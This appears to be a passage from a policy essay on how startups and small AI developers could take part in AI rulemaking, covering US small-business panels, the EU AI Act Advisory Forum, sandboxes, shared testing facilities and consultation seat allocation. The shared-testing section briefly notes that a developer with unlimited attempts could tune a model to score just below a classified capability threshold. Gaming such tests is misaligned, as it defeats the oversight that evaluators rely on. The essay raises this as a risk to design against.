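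The office can also misjudge what small firms want. It asked the EPA to withdraw a water pollution rule, although 80 percent of small businesses supported the rule in a poll cited in the foreword to *Gaming the Rules*. A business group that favoured the rule commissioned the poll, so the true figure may be lower. AI panels would face similar problems, since the obvious groups to nominate startups get money from Google, Apple or Andreessen Horowitz.

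Delay is a weaker objection. Weatherford and White found that the process delayed every rule they studied, but the silica panel can't explain much of the decade-long wait for that rule to be proposed. The panel lasted 60 days in late 2003, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SBREFA*, and the workplace safety agency did not propose the rule until September 2013.

#### Which AI rules the panels would reach

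The law binds only the EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The SBA Office of Advocacy lists no panel convened after 2023. The panel closest to AI was probably the consumer bureau's 2022 panel on automated valuation models, software that estimates what a house is worth.

None of the three agencies covered by the panel law writes rules for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to an under secretary of commerce. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the office of Rep. Trahan, would have put the government's model-testing centre in the Commerce Department too. The panel law also doesn't cover the White House review framework or the September accord.

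Congress could add the Commerce Department to the list of agencies that convene panels, but a panel would take up much of the time available for writing the rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three sets of rules due within 180 days, including criteria for when a modified model counts as substantially changed, which matter to startups that fine-tune models. Choosing representatives and hearing from them could take 75 of those days, or 42 percent. Using one panel for all three sets would save time.

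Even then, there might be no panel, because the law now counts only costs to firms that a rule regulates directly, and a frontier rule regulates very few small firms. Costs to Legion, the litigation software company, would not count.

The *Small Business Regulatory Flexibility Improvements Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would require a panel before any agency proposed a major rule, including one likely to significantly harm competition or innovation. It would also count foreseeable indirect effects on small firms. A House committee approved a companion bill in June 2025, according to *Sen. Rick Scott, Rep. Ben Cline Push to End Overregulation* (Office of Sen. Rick Scott, 2026).

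However, the Senate bill would let the chief counsel for advocacy convene the panels and write their reports. This is a serious flaw because it gives more power to the office that helped trade associations prepare their comments. The workload is also hard to predict. The American Action Forum estimated in 2019 that adding five agencies would produce up to 27 more panels, which it thought manageable, but said that nobody could estimate the number if indirect effects counted.

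The existing law lets officials waive a panel after considering, among other things, whether it would give the firms consulted a competitive advantage over other small firms. This provision would be useful for AI, because a laboratory that learns early what a release test will involve could plan its next model around that test. Publishing the draft on the day the representatives receive it would remove most of that advantage.

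### The AI Act's advisory forum

The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum is a permanent body that advises the Commission and the AI Board, where EU countries are represented. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members and, within the commercial group, between SMEs, including startups, and larger companies.

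On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced 174 members of the AI Act Advisory Forum, about one in four of the more than 700 applicants. Five EU agencies and standards bodies also have permanent places. The appointed members include Nicola Gatti, a professor in Politecnico di Milano's department of electronics and information (*Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026), and Catelijne Muller, the president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI (ALLAI, 2026).

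The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* doesn't give the number of members from startups, but it can be counted from the member list in the Commission's register of expert groups. If "balance" meant equal shares, SMEs would have about 43 seats, far more than startups got at any of the Senate forums. But the law classifies companies by size, not by what they do, so a consultancy, an open-weight developer and a small firm that sells recruitment software could all fill an SME seat.

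The Forum is required to meet only twice a year. If each of its 174 members spoke for one minute, a meeting would last almost three hours, so most of the work will probably happen in the subgroups. A startup would need time for those too, and the Commission's description of the role does not mention pay.

The Forum's most useful power is that the Commission must consult it when preparing a request for new technical standards, before the drafting committee starts work. This power came too late for the first request on high-risk systems and for the code of practice. A separate 60-member Scientific Panel, described in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), will also advise on general-purpose models. Its members are independent experts, not representatives of firms. Officials may therefore get much of their advice on a small model developer's main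 concerns from outside the Forum, even if that developer has a seat on it.

The Forum held its first meeting on 19 June, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026), so it is too early to judge results. Its annual reports will be public and would be much more informative if they recorded what the Commission did with each piece of advice.

### Sandboxes as evidence

When a startup tests a product in a regulatory sandbox, the regulator also learns which instructions confuse people, how long the paperwork takes and which tests a small team can't run. Under the AI Act, SMEs normally enter sandboxes free of charge, so the public covers the cost. The authority writes a report when a firm leaves and publishes findings every year.

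Regulatory sandboxes admit few firms. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which made sandboxes popular in finance, received 146 applications in its first two rounds. It accepted 50, and 41 went on to test. Spain's AI pilot, which Eguiluz and colleagues cite as an early source of practical lessons, chose 12 high-risk systems. If all 27 EU countries admitted 12 systems at a time, the total would be 324.

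A sandbox with only twelve firms, like Spain's pilot, can still help thousands of others if the regulator publishes what it learned. The Spanish AI supervisor published compliance guides after the pilot. Sandboxes could also replace some of the guesswork in the AI Act's cost estimates. Each participant could record its staff hours and legal fees, and regulators could publish the totals by company size. Records from even 50 participants would be better than any cost data now available.

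Those figures would probably be too low, because sandbox firms get free advice and founders who gave up on a regulated product never apply. A sandbox also opens after the law exists, so its evidence can improve guidance and amendments but not the original text.

No trade group represents the firm in a regulatory sandbox, but capture is still possible because an official who has spent a year helping a startup may be reluctant to fail it. Having different staff carry out the final assessment would reduce this risk. Leaks mostly threaten the firm's own trade secrets. The objection that small firms create little frontier risk doesn't apply, since these sandboxes are mainly for products such as recruitment software, not frontier models.

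### Shared testing and public computing

Smaller companies that develop AI models need somewhere to have them tested. The Commerce Department has agreements to test models from a few leading companies, and a testing facility that accepted applications could do the same for companies that officials don't know about.

The facility could also ease the problem of the White House's classified threshold. A small laboratory would submit a model and learn whether it crossed the threshold, without seeing the test questions. The facility would have to limit each company's attempts, because a developer with unlimited attempts could train its model to score just below the threshold.

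The most serious objection to keeping a dozen companies' unreleased models in one building is the risk of theft, because the building would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Testers could reduce that risk by accessing the models through each developer's own servers, though some tests require closer access.

Queues are also a problem, since a facility that ran two tests at a time, each taking three weeks, could handle about 35 models a year. A one-day screening test for every model, with full tests only for those near the frontier, would keep low-risk models from filling the queue. Fees could rise with a company's spending on AI, so that Google paid the full cost and a startup paid little. The risk of capture is mainly in the choice of tests, because the companies with the most testing staff will offer to design them.

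Public computing addresses cost more than access. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and report by 1 January 2027, if the legislature funds the work. The law divides the consortium's 14 seats among universities and research laboratories (four), labour organisations (three), public-interest groups (three) and technology experts (four). It reserves no seat for startups, which are among the cluster's likely users, though a startup founder could be one of the experts.

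At the price assumed earlier, $100 million would pay for one training run at California's frontier threshold or 1,000 projects of $100,000 each. The smaller projects make more sense if the aim is to include small developers. With $100,000, a startup could run a useful safety test or carefully study how a rule affects open-weight models, then bring officials its own results. Europe is planning on a larger scale, with a call for tenders for up to seven "AI Gigafactories", according to the European Commission. Chip makers and cloud companies will benefit from either approach, so their support for public computing is weak evidence of its value to startups.

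### Paying people to take part

Most consultations are free to join, but participants still have to pay for staff time. California's utilities regulator addresses this by paying groups that represent households or small businesses if their work contributes substantially to a decision. Utility customers ultimately bear the cost. Requiring a substantial contribution discourages padding, but groups are paid only after the decision, so they must first finance months of work.

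AI agencies could pay startups to take part in consultations, with half the money paid in advance and half when the firm submits its comments. If an engineer costs a startup $200,000 a year and spends one day a week on a consultation for six months, the work costs $20,000, so supporting ten startups would cost $200,000. The registration fees in the FRONTIER Act could easily cover this, but the large developers paying those fees should have no say in who receives the money.

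If smaller developers are paid to take part in consultations, cash and total funding are better tests of who needs help than revenue, since a rich laboratory may have no sales. Payment could also create professional participants, such as an engineer who sits on eight panels, but a limit of, say, two paid consultations per firm would reduce that risk. Payment should not delay a consultation if applications open at the same time, and it doesn't require giving anyone additional confidential information.

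These proposals would show whether startups stay away because they lack the time or because they aren't interested, which the low response to the American consultation on open-weight models left unclear. They would not make officials listen to the startups that do take part.

### Publishing drafts and guest lists

Releasing the names of small-firm representatives and the panel reports sooner is the easiest reform, and the EPA's panels show why it is needed. The agency kept both private until it proposed a rule, on average 604 days after a panel ended. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took 60 days on average. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration posted names at about the time it sent out its materials, apparently without harm.

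The EPA also failed to keep its plans from lobbyists. It asked representatives not to share its materials but had no procedure to stop them. Associations could obtain the materials from representatives, Weatherford and White found, but outsiders without such contacts had to wait.

Governments have also been careless about disclosing who attends AI meetings. Australia's consultation included live events with 549 places in total, but the government released no participant details, so Aaronson and Moreno could not check who attended or whether any startups were among them.

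Weatherford and White want agencies to publish names and affiliations at least a month before a panel meets, so others can point out conflicts of interest. For AI, the list should also name each firm's main investors and any large laboratory that funds it. This would make capture easier to spot, though it would not prevent it. A month's notice is a small delay, and officials can use the time to prepare.

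Security is a good reason to withhold test questions, but here, as with the White House framework, it rarely justifies concealing who attended or what procedure the agency proposes.

### Thirty seats on pre-release testing

Suppose the Commerce Department plans a consultation on testing models before release, with room for 30 companies, and 258 apply. "Large" and "very large" mean what they do in the FRONTIER Act, and each company counts in only one group.

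The department first ranks applicants by their best model and takes the top 30. It then repeats the selection with seats reserved for each type of company.

| Applicants | Number | Seats by capability | Reserved seats | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large frontier developers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Large frontier developers | 15 | 15 | 7 | −8 |
| Small frontier developers with closed models | 6 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
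| Small open-weight developers | 20 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Startups building on others' models | 200 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Independent testing firms | 12 | 0 | 4 | +4 |

Reserving seats takes none away from the five leaders. Most of the companies that lose seats are just behind them, but two small frontier developers also lose theirs. That is a bad result, because a long review hurts a company with one model the most. The department could fix it by giving the five leaders three seats between them and admitting all six small frontier developers. The leaders know the most about testing, but three of them can explain it in person and the other two can submit written comments.

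The 200 startups are harder to represent because they have only five seats. If a trade association chose the five representatives, they would probably share its views. A lottery among qualified applicants would be fairer, but companies backed by the same investor could still win most of the seats. If one investor had stakes in 60 of the 200, the chance of this would be about one in six. Limiting each investor's companies to one seat would prevent it.

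Reviews affect startups with no model of their own because they determine when customers get a model and what happens if officials withdraw it. Large developers could fairly object that these startups create little frontier risk and know little about testing for it, so the department could hold two sessions. Developers and testing firms with security clearance would discuss the tests, and all 30 companies would discuss timing, notice and early access. At the second session, a founder like Legion's could explain how much warning a customer needs before a model goes offline, without learning how the government tests for cyberattacks.
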